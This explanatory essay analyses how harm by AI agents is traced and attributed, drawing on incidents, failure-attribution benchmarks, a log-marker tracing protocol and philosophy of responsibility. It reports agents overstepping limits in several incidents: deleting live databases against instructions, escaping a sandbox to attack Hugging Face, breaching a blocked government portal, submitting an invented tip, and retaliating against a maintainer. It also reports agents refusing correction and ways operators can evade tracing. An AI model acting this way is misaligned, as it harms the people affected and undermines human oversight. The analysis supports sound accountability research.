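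Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) describes a separate case that fits this explanation, in which the model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping beforehand. The explanation is a poor fit for the Philadelphia tip because no restriction blocked the model. Training a model to respect restrictions might therefore not have prevented the tip. The model would have needed to recognise that inventing a witness statement was wrong even though no rule mentioned it.

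### Confused deputies and the exposure at Meta

A program's permissions can also mislead reviewers when the person making the request lacks them. In what computer scientists call the confused deputy problem, the program uses its own permissions to carry out that person's request.

The programmer Norm Hardy named the confused deputy problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users choose a file for its debugging output. One user entered the name of a file in the protected directory that held the company's billing records, and the compiler overwrote them. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

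AI agents easily become deputies of this kind because they accept requests in ordinary language. In *Agents of Chaos*, for example, an agent deleted its owner's mail server at someone else's request. Hardy's compiler received file names and commands separately, but a language model receives its principal's instructions and the contents of an incoming email as one stream of text and can't reliably tell which parts to obey. If a stranger emailed the museum's agent asking it to remove the registers, and the agent complied, the storage system would record a valid deletion by a valid login. There might be a culprit, but the access log would point to the wrong party.

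A common remedy is to make the deputy act with the permissions of whoever is asking. The compiler would then have refused to touch the billing file, and the museum's agent would have refused the stranger. This doesn't help when the person asking has extensive permissions. Kiro reportedly inherited its operator's permissions, roughly as the remedy recommends, and so had enough access to delete the environment.

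The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that in March 2026 a Meta engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted an answer on the forum without authorisation. A second employee acted on the advice, and this gave employees without the necessary clearance access to systems containing sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said that nobody had misused user data.

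*Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed the agent's guidance was faulty. The agent itself only posted a message on a forum. The employee made the harmful change, using permissions that came with the job, so a reviewer who relied on the access log would find a human error and might never look at the forum. Blaming the employee or the agent alone would miss either why the advice seemed trustworthy or how one person could expose the data without anyone else checking the change.

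### Whether over-broad permission is the root cause

Many security specialists would say that most of these cases do have a root cause, because someone gave the agent too much access. SecurityBuzz's *When Agents Decide to "Fix" It* collects such comments about an incident at PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental companies. A coding agent ran into a login problem in a test copy of the company's system. It tried to fix the problem by deleting something, and a single command destroyed the live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The agent had been told not to do anything destructive without permission, but the access token it used also worked on the live system. Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, said the agent had "guessed wrong with root access", meaning unlimited control.

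A review's most useful finding is often that a user or program had more access than its job required, because the organisation can change access quickly. Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access it needs.

An agent's permissions do not explain such harm in general, because harm through an authorised channel requires permission by definition. A bookkeeper who steals from an employer needs access to the accounts, but that access does not explain the theft, because honest bookkeepers need it too. Taking away all of an agent's permissions would prevent a recurrence, but it would also leave the agent unable to work.

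To show that a permission was too broad, and not merely that it allowed the harm, reviewers should be able to describe a narrower one that would have allowed the job and prevented the harm. They should also be able to explain why a careful person would have chosen it before knowing the outcome. The PocketOS finding easily meets both conditions, since an agent working on a test copy had no need to reach the live database. The Replit finding meets them for the same reason, and Replit's later separation of its databases shows that the narrower arrangement was practical. Amazon's finding also meets them if the role was broader than the company intended, because the role then failed a standard that existed before the outage. Amazon's explanation would then be sound but incomplete, as it leaves out why the agent chose to delete anything.

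The museum case is harder to judge. The agent had to remove files to tidy the archive, but a recovery period would have let it do so without destroying anything, and would be a sensible precaution with any new contractor.

Saying that the agent had too much access does not explain the misdirected email. The agent needed both the customer records and the ability to send messages. A rule that blocked only the wrong recipients would require identifying the right ones, which is the judgement the agent got wrong. Restricting the agent to a fixed list of addresses would help in some businesses but make it useless in others. Without a workable restriction, saying that the agent had too much access only restates that it could send the email.

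At Meta, stopping the agent from posting would have blocked that route, but the engineer could have pasted the same advice into the forum by hand. Requiring a second person to approve the employee's change would have been a more promising restriction. In Philadelphia, the police can't close a public tip line to strangers, but Anthropic could have barred the model from submitting forms during a test on random websites, and a cautious designer might have thought of this. According to Ghaffary, Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, which lowers the risk but also makes the tests less like the conditions in which people use the model.

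Huang sees a deeper problem with explanations based on permission. People authorise tasks and computer systems control individual operations, but harm appears in outcomes. A record could list 47 approved steps without showing what outcome they would produce. Huang draws on a Google DeepMind proposal that nobody should give an agent a task unless software can verify the outcome automatically. That would rule out much useful work, including the museum's, because no program can verify that an archive has lost nothing of value.

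The argument is strongest when many individually harmless steps combine to cause harm, but the best-documented failures here are simpler. At PocketOS, one command did the damage, and blocking that command would have prevented it. An organisation that hasn't yet restricted such commands has little reason to start with the harder problem of combined steps.

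## Tracing an incident to an agent and to a person

In the PocketOS and Replit incidents, nobody doubted which agent had issued the destructive command or who had been running it. In other incidents, one or both of those facts are unknown. Reid and colleagues distinguish causal attribution (finding the agent and the step that caused the incident) from principal attribution (finding the person or organisation behind the agent).

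Tracing an incident to an agent and tracing it to a person can each succeed without the other. If a stranger's agent gets the parish registers deleted through the storage company's public form, the museum may be able to identify the exact request but not the person whose agent sent it. A bank that runs 20 agents knows who is responsible for all of them, but may not know which one closed a customer's account.

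### How each kind of attribution fails

Causal attribution can fail when the records are fragmented. Reid and colleagues call the identification trivial when there is a single agent, but when agents work together, each one's records cover only part of what happened. In the three-organisation version of the museum's case, the museum's log shows that its agent renamed a folder, the records firm's log shows a change of priority, and the storage company's log shows a routine deletion. Each log is accurate, but none explains the loss on its own. To connect them, investigators need identifiers that mean the same thing in all three.

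Reid and colleagues recommend logging every action, message and intermediate output under a persistent identifier for each running copy of an agent, since two copies of one model can act differently. They also suggest recording what an agent inferred from the information it received. In the museum case, this would preserve the agent's inference that "copy" meant a duplicate, which a list of file operations leaves out. Where several organisations are involved, they propose a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed, in which each participant cryptographically signs its own entries. Signing commits a participant to its account of events but doesn't prove that the account is true.

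Even with complete records, people can struggle to say which step was decisive. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file named like an exported mailing list. Every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them that there was no list. The invention came first, but the agents might have dropped the error if the empty file had not existed, and they would have lost much less time if they had accepted correction.

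When the causes of an incident are spread across many steps and none is decisive, investigators can attribute the harm only to the participating agents as a group. This leaves open whether anyone is responsible.

Reid and colleagues treat broken records and hard-to-identify steps as problems that better record-keeping would address. They are clearly right about broken records, but better records probably wouldn't settle which step was decisive. Someone who had read the whole AI Village chat could still argue that either o3 or Sonnet took it.

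Principal attribution also fails in three ways, all of which could happen at the museum:

- Several users share credentials. If the agent and two human archivists all use one login, the log shows a deletion that any of them could have made.
- One agent serves several people, and nobody records whose request it is handling. The museum can then see that the agent deleted the folder, but not whether the collections manager or the finance office had asked for the savings.
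- The agent has an identity of its own, but no record links it to an owner, perhaps because the employee who set it up never registered one.

Within a single organisation, mature technology can close all three gaps. The organisation registers each agent in the system that manages staff access, names an owner for it, and never lets it use a person's credentials.

No one has the authority to issue identities to everybody on the open internet. A commercial platform can label its own agents, but a person who runs an agent at home has no comparable issuer, and an agent that has behaved badly can return under a new name. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could confirm only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues. Voluntary standards that let an agent present a verifiable credential when it visits a website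 will help honest operators prove who they are. But operators who want to stay hidden can choose not to adopt them, and a website that blocked every agent without a credential would also block many harmless ones.

### Finding the decisive step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI models can do the causal part of this work. They collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, which had been trying to answer questions that required tools such as a web browser. An algorithm had assembled every system except Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents that supplied 58 of the runs.

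In the Who&When benchmark, an agent's mistake in a failed run is a decisive error if the run would have succeeded with that step corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. If several mistakes qualify, only the earliest counts. Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs and judging what a correction would have changed. Together they spent about 84 hours on the task, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

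Zhang and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-4o search the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent (53.5% correct), while reading step by step worked best for naming the step (14.2% correct). Random guessing would have found the step about 12% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of system. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the step.

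Methods from 2026 do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map which later steps used information from which earlier ones, then follows suspected errors forwards and backwards along that map. In one example, the question was how many films appear in two rankings. An agent retrieved a table at step 12, a second agent compared the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five. The correct answer was six. The table contained the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, but the second agent had overlooked it, so the method picked step 16 as the error, as the human experts had.

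*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces errors in a similar way and also looks for loops in which agents repeat something that doesn't work.

| Method | Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each column | Who&When, average of both kinds of system | 53.5% | 14.2% |
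| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, algorithm-assembled systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all runs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs (89 for the agent score) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Most of the progress on Who&When seems to come from tracing how information moved, and less from stronger models. When Deng and colleagues repeated the whole-log method with three newer models, it still found the right step in only 15% to 18% of runs. It isn't clear which method is now best. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) report that their method had higher step accuracy than the ten others they tested, with much less computation, but they did not compare it with Deng and colleagues' method.

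The 80.3% in the last row should be read more cautiously. Who&When Pro is a newer collection of 12,326 failures. Its makers took successful runs, injected one error into each, and kept the cases in which the run then failed, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. The resulting labels are firmer than expert judgement because the injected error is known to have changed the outcome. But the test is also easier, since the plain whole-log method finds about 70% of the errors.

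Some of the errors may be easy to find without understanding what went wrong. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined the two agent systems in Who&When Pro that record the agents' reasoning. A simple word-based classifier that read each step in isolation found 95% to 100% of the injected errors. In one of the systems, the recorded reasoning nearly always stopped at the error, so picking the last step with reasoning was enough to find it. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost perfectly, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. Models without such training lost nine points at most. Deng and colleagues did not train their models on the labels, so this shortcut probably explains little of their score. But real incidents contain no injected errors, so the results on Who&When are the better guide.

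There may be no single correct answer to what caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step they thought had contributed to a failure. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might fault an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another might consider either order acceptable.

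Other teams report more agreement. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators each picked the critical step in 486 failed runs. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, they reached 0.91 on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and 0.67 on longer programming tasks. On a similar measure, annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reached 0.72 when picking the agent and 0.64 when picking the step. The tasks probably account for part of the difference. A customer-service agent has written policies to follow, so its annotators share a standard. There are many acceptable ways to research a question or repair a program, and tidying an archive is closer to those tasks.

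An incident team can use a method that finds the right step half the time to produce leads for someone to check, but it would be a poor basis for deciding who was at fault. Zhang and colleagues also found that even their weak methods correctly identified which agent failed most often across many runs, which helps an organisation decide what to fix.

These benchmarks also consider only the steps that agents took. In the museum case, any of the methods would have to select something the agent did, because the broad login and the misleading folder name are not steps in the log. In this research, the "responsible agent" is the one whose step went wrong, and investigators shouldn't take the phrase as a finding about who must answer for the incident.

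### Two cases with a hidden principal

The post attacking Scott Shambaugh was easy to trace to an agent because its posts and proposed code were public under the name it used, MJ Rathbun. In February 2026, the agent offered code to matplotlib, and Shambaugh declined it because the maintainers had reserved that task for human newcomers. The agent then looked through his past contributions and published a post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. It did all of this through channels open to anyone.

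The agent's name did not identify the person running it. People run OpenClaw on their own computers, so no company has a list of its agents and their owners. The operator said anonymously that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and that they switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did.

The operator denied ordering the attack, and nobody outside could check this. Finding the operator would have provided a name and might also have provided evidence. A company that hosts a model can log what the agent sends to the model, including the agent's instructions, which would show whether anyone had told the agent to retaliate.

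The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows the same difficulty in tracing, although it has little bearing on harm through authorised channels. According to Chocron and colleagues, the agent that broke in had escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, while OpenAI was evaluating it. OpenAI noticed anomalous activity in the evaluation, but until the two companies' investigations connected, the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI or ask it to intervene.

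Hugging Face could defend itself without knowing who was attacking, much as NIST's older guidance advised, but it could block only the actions aimed at its own systems. OpenAI could stop the agent itself, which would matter more if an agent were attacking several organisations at once.

Both of these victims knew that something had happened, but the Philadelphia police did not notice the false tip, so any tracing had to start with Anthropic. The police would not have heard of it sooner if there had been a better way to answer victims' questions, because no victim was asking.

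### From a victim's report to an account

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent whose model runs on a vendor's servers. The vendor here is whichever company hosts the model, including services that host models other companies have released openly. To link what the victim saw to a customer account in the vendor's logs, the protocol puts something recognisable in front of the agent and then searches the logs for it:

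1. The victim reports the harm to an authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, whose requests the vendors have agreed to handle.
2. The authority places a marker in material that the agent will read. It might put an unusual reference code in a reply to a message from the agent, or plant a file where the agent is likely to look next.
3. The agent passes the material to its model, which puts the marker in the vendor's log. The authority notes the time.
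4. The authority doesn't know which vendor hosts the model, so it sends the marker and a narrow time window to every participating vendor.
5. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window and ranks any matches.
6. A vendor that finds a match looks up the account. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or pass the result to the authority for further investigation or legal process.

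The method works best while the agent is still active, because an agent that submitted one deletion request to the museum's storage company and never came back would read no new markers. However, any distinctive text the agent has already read can serve as a marker. If the form had shown every visitor a unique confirmation number, the authority could ask vendors to search their logs for that number afterwards, provided the agent had passed the page to its model and the vendor still had the log.

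A reference code is enough when the operator isn't trying to hide. An operator who is trying to hide can use software to rewrite everything before it reaches the model, which destroys the code. In these cases the authority uses properties of the content that survive rewriting, such as a caller's mood combined with a way of framing the topic. Each property is common on its own, so the authority secretly draws k properties from a longer list, and the vendor reports sessions that contain at least m of those k.

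To escape, the operator has to remove at least k − m + 1 of the chosen properties without knowing which they are. In the tests on conversations, the list had 30 properties, of which the authority used five (k = 5) and the vendor required three (m = 3). An operator who always removed the same 15 would have an even chance of removing at least three of the five, and would have to remove 28 to be certain of escaping. The agent also needs to understand these properties to do its job, so removing them should make it perform worse.

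Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on computer-generated conversations, on real web pages, and on an agent that tried to solve 15 hacking challenges. When nothing filtered the agent's input, they recovered every code that they had placed in the conversations and the challenges. The subtler markers gave these results, with five properties in each case:

| Setting and number required | Found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
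|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations, 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges, 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, an operator who knows the full list of properties alters each one that the software finds. This defeats the protocol in most short conversations. In a separate test with nine properties, it was less effective, and the vendor still found 84.7% of the marked conversations. It also doubled the length of the messages and removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them. An operator can instead discard every conversation that might be marked, but under a strict matching rule this meant discarding 84% of the ordinary ones.

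False matches look like the more serious weakness. Suppose 100,000 conversations are active at a vendor during the time window. At a rate of 1.5%, about 1,500 of them would match by accident, alongside the one the authority wants. Requiring six properties out of nine cuts the rate to 0.2%, or about 200 conversations, but then the vendor misses roughly a fifth of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the output as a list of candidates for people to review. A long random code has almost no accidental matches, so the protocol is far more precise for careless operators than for determined ones.

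The work needed to run the protocol depends on the number of sessions active in the window, not the size of the whole log. In a speed test on up to 13,000 documents, search time for exact codes rose in proportion to the number of documents. Searching for the subtler properties takes more work because the vendor must run a classifier over every active session and briefly store the data it needs. The researchers do not estimate what this would cost a large vendor or how much staff time it would take to review the candidates.

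### Where the protocol stops

The protocol depends on the vendor to keep logs, search them honestly and not warn its customer. Chocron and colleagues assume that it does all three, and they leave dishonest vendors out of their analysis. If a vendor declines to take part, the authority can't tell whether the agent's model runs there, so the effect is the same as if the vendor had found nothing. A law could require vendors to answer authorised requests, but only vendors within its jurisdiction.

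Vendors have no logs of agents that run on the operator's own hardware, so this kind of tracing doesn't cover them. Chocron and colleagues argue that even criminals often use hosted models, because those are the most capable, and they cite a suspected state-sponsored group that ran an espionage campaign through Anthropic's Claude Code. Sophisticated attackers may need that capability, but harassing someone or filling in a web form takes much less, and a downloadable model may well be good enough. If tracing became routine, operators with something to hide would also have a new reason to switch to models they can run themselves.

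Privacy limits how widely anyone should use the protocol. Unlike compulsory identification, it doesn't require ordinary operators to disclose who they are to every website their agents visit. The vendor runs the search itself, so the authority never sees unrelated conversations. But the vendor must keep searchable logs, and a government could use the same procedure to find out who runs an agent that criticises it. Chocron and colleagues recommend accepting requests only from authorised parties, recording those requests for audit and having people review matches before anyone acts. How well these safeguards work will depend on who decides which parties are authorised.

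Even a correct match identifies an account, not necessarily a person. A company's account may cover hundreds of employees and many agents, which brings back the problem of shared credentials. A criminal may have opened the account with stolen details. The operator may also be a victim. If a web page contains hidden instructions that make a visiting agent steal data, the search will find the agent's operator but not the person who wrote the instructions.

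In Shambaugh's case, the protocol might well have worked. The agent was reading comments on its proposed code, so a maintainer could have posted one containing a marker. Using several providers would not have protected the operator if all of them had taken part, because the marker would have been in the logs of whichever provider's model processed the comment. Shambaugh would still have needed an authority willing to make the request and a legal basis for obtaining the operator's name. At Hugging Face, a planted file could have led to OpenAI sooner if OpenAI had been able to search its internal test logs in the same way as its customer logs.

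### Which situations tracing resolves

Tracing helps most when nobody knows whose agent did the harm. If the agent used a hosted model and the vendor cooperates, a reference code may be enough to find the account. Tracing also helps when the operator is known only by a pseudonym, as in Shambaugh's case, because a court can compel answers from someone it can identify. It doesn't help when a records firm has gone bankrupt, because the firm's name is already known.

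When agents from three organisations each contribute to a loss, good records and shared identifiers can show every step from the renamed folder to the deletion. This is useful because any of the three organisations could then change its own step to prevent a repeat. The history society would have a complete explanation, but even a better tracing method could not single out one organisation as responsible, because no step was decisive and each organisation had acted sensibly.

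In the remaining situation, where everyone is known and nobody seems to have been careless, tracing can confirm that conclusion but might also overturn it. For example, a full log could show that the records firm's agent had flagged the folder as possibly unique and that an employee had dismissed the warning, in which case somebody was at fault.

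## Whether anyone is responsible when no step was decisive

People may conclude that nobody was responsible for an incident even when they have a complete record of it. They usually argue that no single step decided the outcome and that everyone behaved reasonably. The first claim is about causation and the second is about blame, so a reviewer can accept one without accepting the other.

### The but-for test

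Courts in English-speaking countries usually begin with the but-for test. They ask whether the victim would have suffered the same harm but for the defendant's action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains. If the harm would have happened anyway, the action was not a cause of it.

In the museum's case with three organisations, this test identifies three causes and gives the society no reason to pick one. The registers would have survived if any one of the three agents had skipped its step, but no step was enough to cause the loss by itself. *Agents of Chaos* describes a similar case, in which an agent deleted its owner's mail server at a stranger's request. The paper lists five candidates for fault: the stranger, the agent, the owner who had not set up access controls, the developers of the software that gave the agent unrestricted control of its machine,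 and the company whose training had produced such a persuadable model. The deletion probably depended on all five.

Redundant contributions create the opposite difficulty. Suppose that ten firms each run a trading agent, all ten agents hold the same asset, and its price collapses if at least six of them sell on the same day. One day, all ten sell. If any one agent had not sold, the other nine sales would still have caused the collapse. Under the but-for test, therefore, no single sale was a cause, although together the sales plainly brought the price down.

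Diffuse causation can take either form, and the form affects what it takes to prevent a repeat. Where every step was necessary, any one organisation can prevent a repeat by changing its own rule. In the trading case, one firm holding back is not enough, because at least five of the ten firms have to do so.

Where the but-for test fails, lawyers often use the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an action is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was sufficient for the harm but would not have been without that action. Any six of the ten sales form such a set, so all ten count as causes. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) suggests using the test for incidents that involve AI. It requires only that an actor was *a* cause, so investigators don't have to argue about which cause was most important.

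*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) criticizes the NESS test for not defining "sufficient". In one example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison can work. Drinking the poisoned tea looks sufficient for death, which would make Claire a cause of Pamela's death even though the bullet killed Pamela.

Courts have imposed liability even when no single act was necessary for the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they do so when each of two culpable acts was sufficient, and also when any two of three factors would have been. But these rules developed in cases where defendants had behaved badly, and they are less help to someone who lost money because ten sensible firms sold on the same day.

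### Degrees of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) measures responsibility by degree, whereas causation is normally all or nothing. Under its definition, an action can be a cause even if the outcome did not depend on it, as long as the outcome would have depended on it had certain other things been different. The action's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make it decisive. An action that was already decisive has k = 0 and a degree of 1, and an action that was not a cause has a degree of 0. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

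If all ten trading agents sell, each sale would become decisive only if four of the other agents held back, leaving exactly six sellers. So k is 4, and each seller has a degree of responsibility of 1/5. If exactly six agents sell, each of them has a degree of 1, and the four that held back have a degree of 0.

| Agents that sell | k | Degree of each seller | Sum of the sellers' degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
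| 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 1/3 | 2.67 |
| 9 | 3 | 1/4 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 4 | 1/5 | 2 |

The last column shows why the degrees should not be treated as shares of the loss. If the collapse cost investors $1 million and each of the ten firms paid a fifth of that, the investors would collect $2 million. With six sellers, they would collect $6 million. A degree measures how close an action came to being decisive, so each additional seller lowers the degree of all the others, even though none of them has behaved any better.

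Dividing a bill requires a different calculation. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses the Shapley value, a method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. If the contributors join one at a time, each one's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which its arrival completes the result. Ten identical sellers get a tenth each, and six get a sixth each.

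The two measures also differ when contributors are not alike. The same paper describes three players: players 1 and 3 are responsible as a pair, and so are players 2 and 3. Each player has a degree of 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both pairs. The Shapley value is 2/3 for player 3 and 1/6 for each of the others. Those shares add up to one, so they could be used to divide a bill, but they don't determine whether a contributor who did nothing wrong should pay anything.

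Halpern calls the formula 1/(k + 1) naive and suggests alternatives, including 1/2^k, which would give each of the ten sellers only 1/16. The result also depends on which options the investigator thinks each actor had. In an example Halpern takes from the legal literature, one defendant discharges 15 units of waste and another 13, and 14 units are enough to cause an injury. If the bigger polluter could only discharge everything or nothing, the smaller discharge was not a cause. If the bigger polluter could have discharged any amount, the smaller discharge was a cause, because it would have made the difference if the bigger polluter had discharged, say, four units. Investigators would face the same difficulty with a trading agent, because whether it "could have" sold half its holding depends on its tools, its instructions and how the model tends to behave.

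Judgments about responsibility still depend on these assumptions when a program computes them. For *Attributing Responsibility in AI-Induced Incidents*, Ge and Zhu (2024) wrote a program that searches for the most coherent set of claims about who was responsible. They tried it on a case in which a doctor follows an AI system's wrong advice, and it divided responsibility between the doctor and the system differently depending on the starting beliefs.

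The calculation so far leaves out what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern account for this with a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an actor should expect to have, given its beliefs before it acts. They multiply the actor's degree of responsibility in each situation it considers possible by the probability of that situation, then add the results. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds a live bullet and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

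Suppose one of the trading firms sees a 99% chance that fewer than five other agents will sell and a 1% chance that exactly five will. Its sale would be harmless in the first case and decisive in the second, so its degree of blame is 0.01. But suppose the firm could have learned with one phone call that most of the agents run on the same model and tend to sell together. A firm that knew this might have expected fewer than five other sales with a probability of 40%, exactly five with 40%, and all nine with 20%. Its degree of blame would be 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/5, or 0.44.

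The firm did the same thing in both versions. Its degree of blame is 0.01 if the reviewer uses what the firm believed, and 0.44 if the reviewer uses what the firm should have found out. Chockler and Halpern leave that choice open. They also say their definitions do not capture moral responsibility, because they deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives an actor had.

### An unclear cause and a known party

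Investigators can be unsure about the cause of an incident and still know which party to question, as with the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues report that OpenAI suspected a combination of individually promising changes, which were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Outsiders can't tell from this whether every change was necessary to produce the flattery. But OpenAI made all the changes and released them together, so nobody needs to settle the causal question before asking it for an explanation.

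Whether OpenAI was at fault depends on its testing. Testing each change separately can't reveal an effect that appears only when the changes are combined, so a company that combines changes has good reason to test them together too. A reviewer could ask whether OpenAI did this and how it weighed the results.

In the museum's case, by contrast, the three agents belonged to three organisations. No organisation had all three rules, so each could test its own agent thoroughly without seeing how the rules combined.

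### The responsibility-gap argument

Finding the right party to question still leaves open whether that party deserves blame. The argument that a learning machine can create a responsibility gap has three premises:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what produced it and could have foreseen it.
2. When a learning machine does harm, there may be no person who had enough control or foresight, and the machine itself cannot deserve blame.
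3. Somebody nevertheless seems to deserve blame.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the classic account of this problem. People traditionally hold the manufacturer or the operator responsible for what a machine does. It is fair to hold operators responsible for using a machine when they know from its manual how it will behave. But a machine that keeps learning may come to behave in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict, even in principle, and Matthias concluded that it would be wrong to hold either responsible for that behaviour. Society would then have to stop using such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

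In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime, and considered blaming the programmer, the commanding officer or the weapon. The programmer and the officer could not control or predict what the weapon would do, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow thought that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for such deaths, so he concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

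Responsibility can also be hard to assign when no learning machine is involved, as in the problem of many hands, which Dennis Thompson described among government officials in 1980. Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea to computing in 1996 and described three further obstacles: people excuse harm as the result of bugs, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software without accepting liability for it. Many hands can hide responsibility that individuals do bear, whereas in a responsibility gap no one is responsible, and one operator with one machine may be enough to create such a gap. The museum's case with three organisations could involve both.

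In 2016, John Danaher described a psychological problem, the retribution gap. People want somebody punished for a serious harm, but a machine is not a suitable target and there may be no human who deserves punishment. Danaher warned that people might then look for scapegoats. The mock jurors who had blamed an AI system behaved somewhat like this. When the researchers told them that the system could not bear fault, the jurors shifted part of its share of the blame to the victim or the user, without any new evidence.

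### What blame requires

Blame is widely thought to require control and foresight, but it is only one part of responsibility. Porter and colleagues also include the duties that come with a role, so the museum's director can owe the society an explanation even if nobody deserves blame.

Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that includes asking for reasons, criticising what someone evidently values and demanding that they change. New technology may disrupt some parts of this practice, but Tigard thinks people can adapt the rest. The argument shows that "nobody is responsible" is usually too broad. It is less successful against someone who agrees that people should explain themselves but still sees a gap because none of them deserves to suffer for what happened.

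People can be blamed for a harm without having predicted the exact act that caused it. An owner who knows that their dog bites can be blamed when it bites a visitor, even if they couldn't have predicted which visitor. Similarly, an operator who knows that AI agents tend to work around obstacles can be blamed for the kind of harm this tendency would lead people to expect. If blame required predicting the exact act, hardly anyone who runs an agent would deserve it, because operators use agents so that they don't have to plan each step.

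### The decision to deploy

Johannes Himmelreich used autonomous weapons in 2019 to challenge the premise that nobody has enough control to be responsible. A commander who decides whether to send a weapon has some control over whether it does harm, even if the weapon selects the target, contrary to what defenders of the responsibility gap assume. The same reasoning applies to a company that chooses an agent's task, tools and permissions.

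A recent incident shows the strength and the limits of this reply. The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI told an internal research agent to collect public information about spending on medicine. When Australia's Medicare statistics portal blocked its requests, the agent tried other approaches until it gained access to both public and non-public files. An OpenAI spokesperson said the models "took actions we did not intend". The columnist argues that OpenAI's staff chose the assignment and designed the restrictions, and that blaming the AI would be like blaming a bullet for a shooting.

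The bullet is a poor comparison because nobody aimed the agent at the non-public files. Whether OpenAI's staff were at fault depends on what they could have expected. Replit's agent had deleted a live database against instructions 11 months earlier, so it was already known that agents can go beyond what people ask of them. That gave the staff a reason to limit what a research agent could do when a website refused its requests. But they might have installed restrictions that failed in a way nobody had seen before, so the earlier incident doesn't show that they ignored the risk.

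The column is more convincing about what happened next. The agent got into the system on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August but told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a general mailbox. The agent had no part in that last delay. People at OpenAI knew about the intrusion for 30 days and could have reported it at any time, so the responsibility-gap argument does not excuse them. Much of the conduct that reviewers can fairly criticise after an incident is of this kind.

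The law sometimes treats a later act as breaking the causal chain between an earlier act and the harm. In Halpern's example, Anne negligently spills petrol. If Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, Anne is still a cause of the fire, but if he does so maliciously, the law no longer counts her as one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the later actor must be a responsible agent who acts voluntarily and with great culpability. An AI agent does not seem to qualify, so its operator would struggle to argue that the agent's choice broke the chain between deployment and harm.

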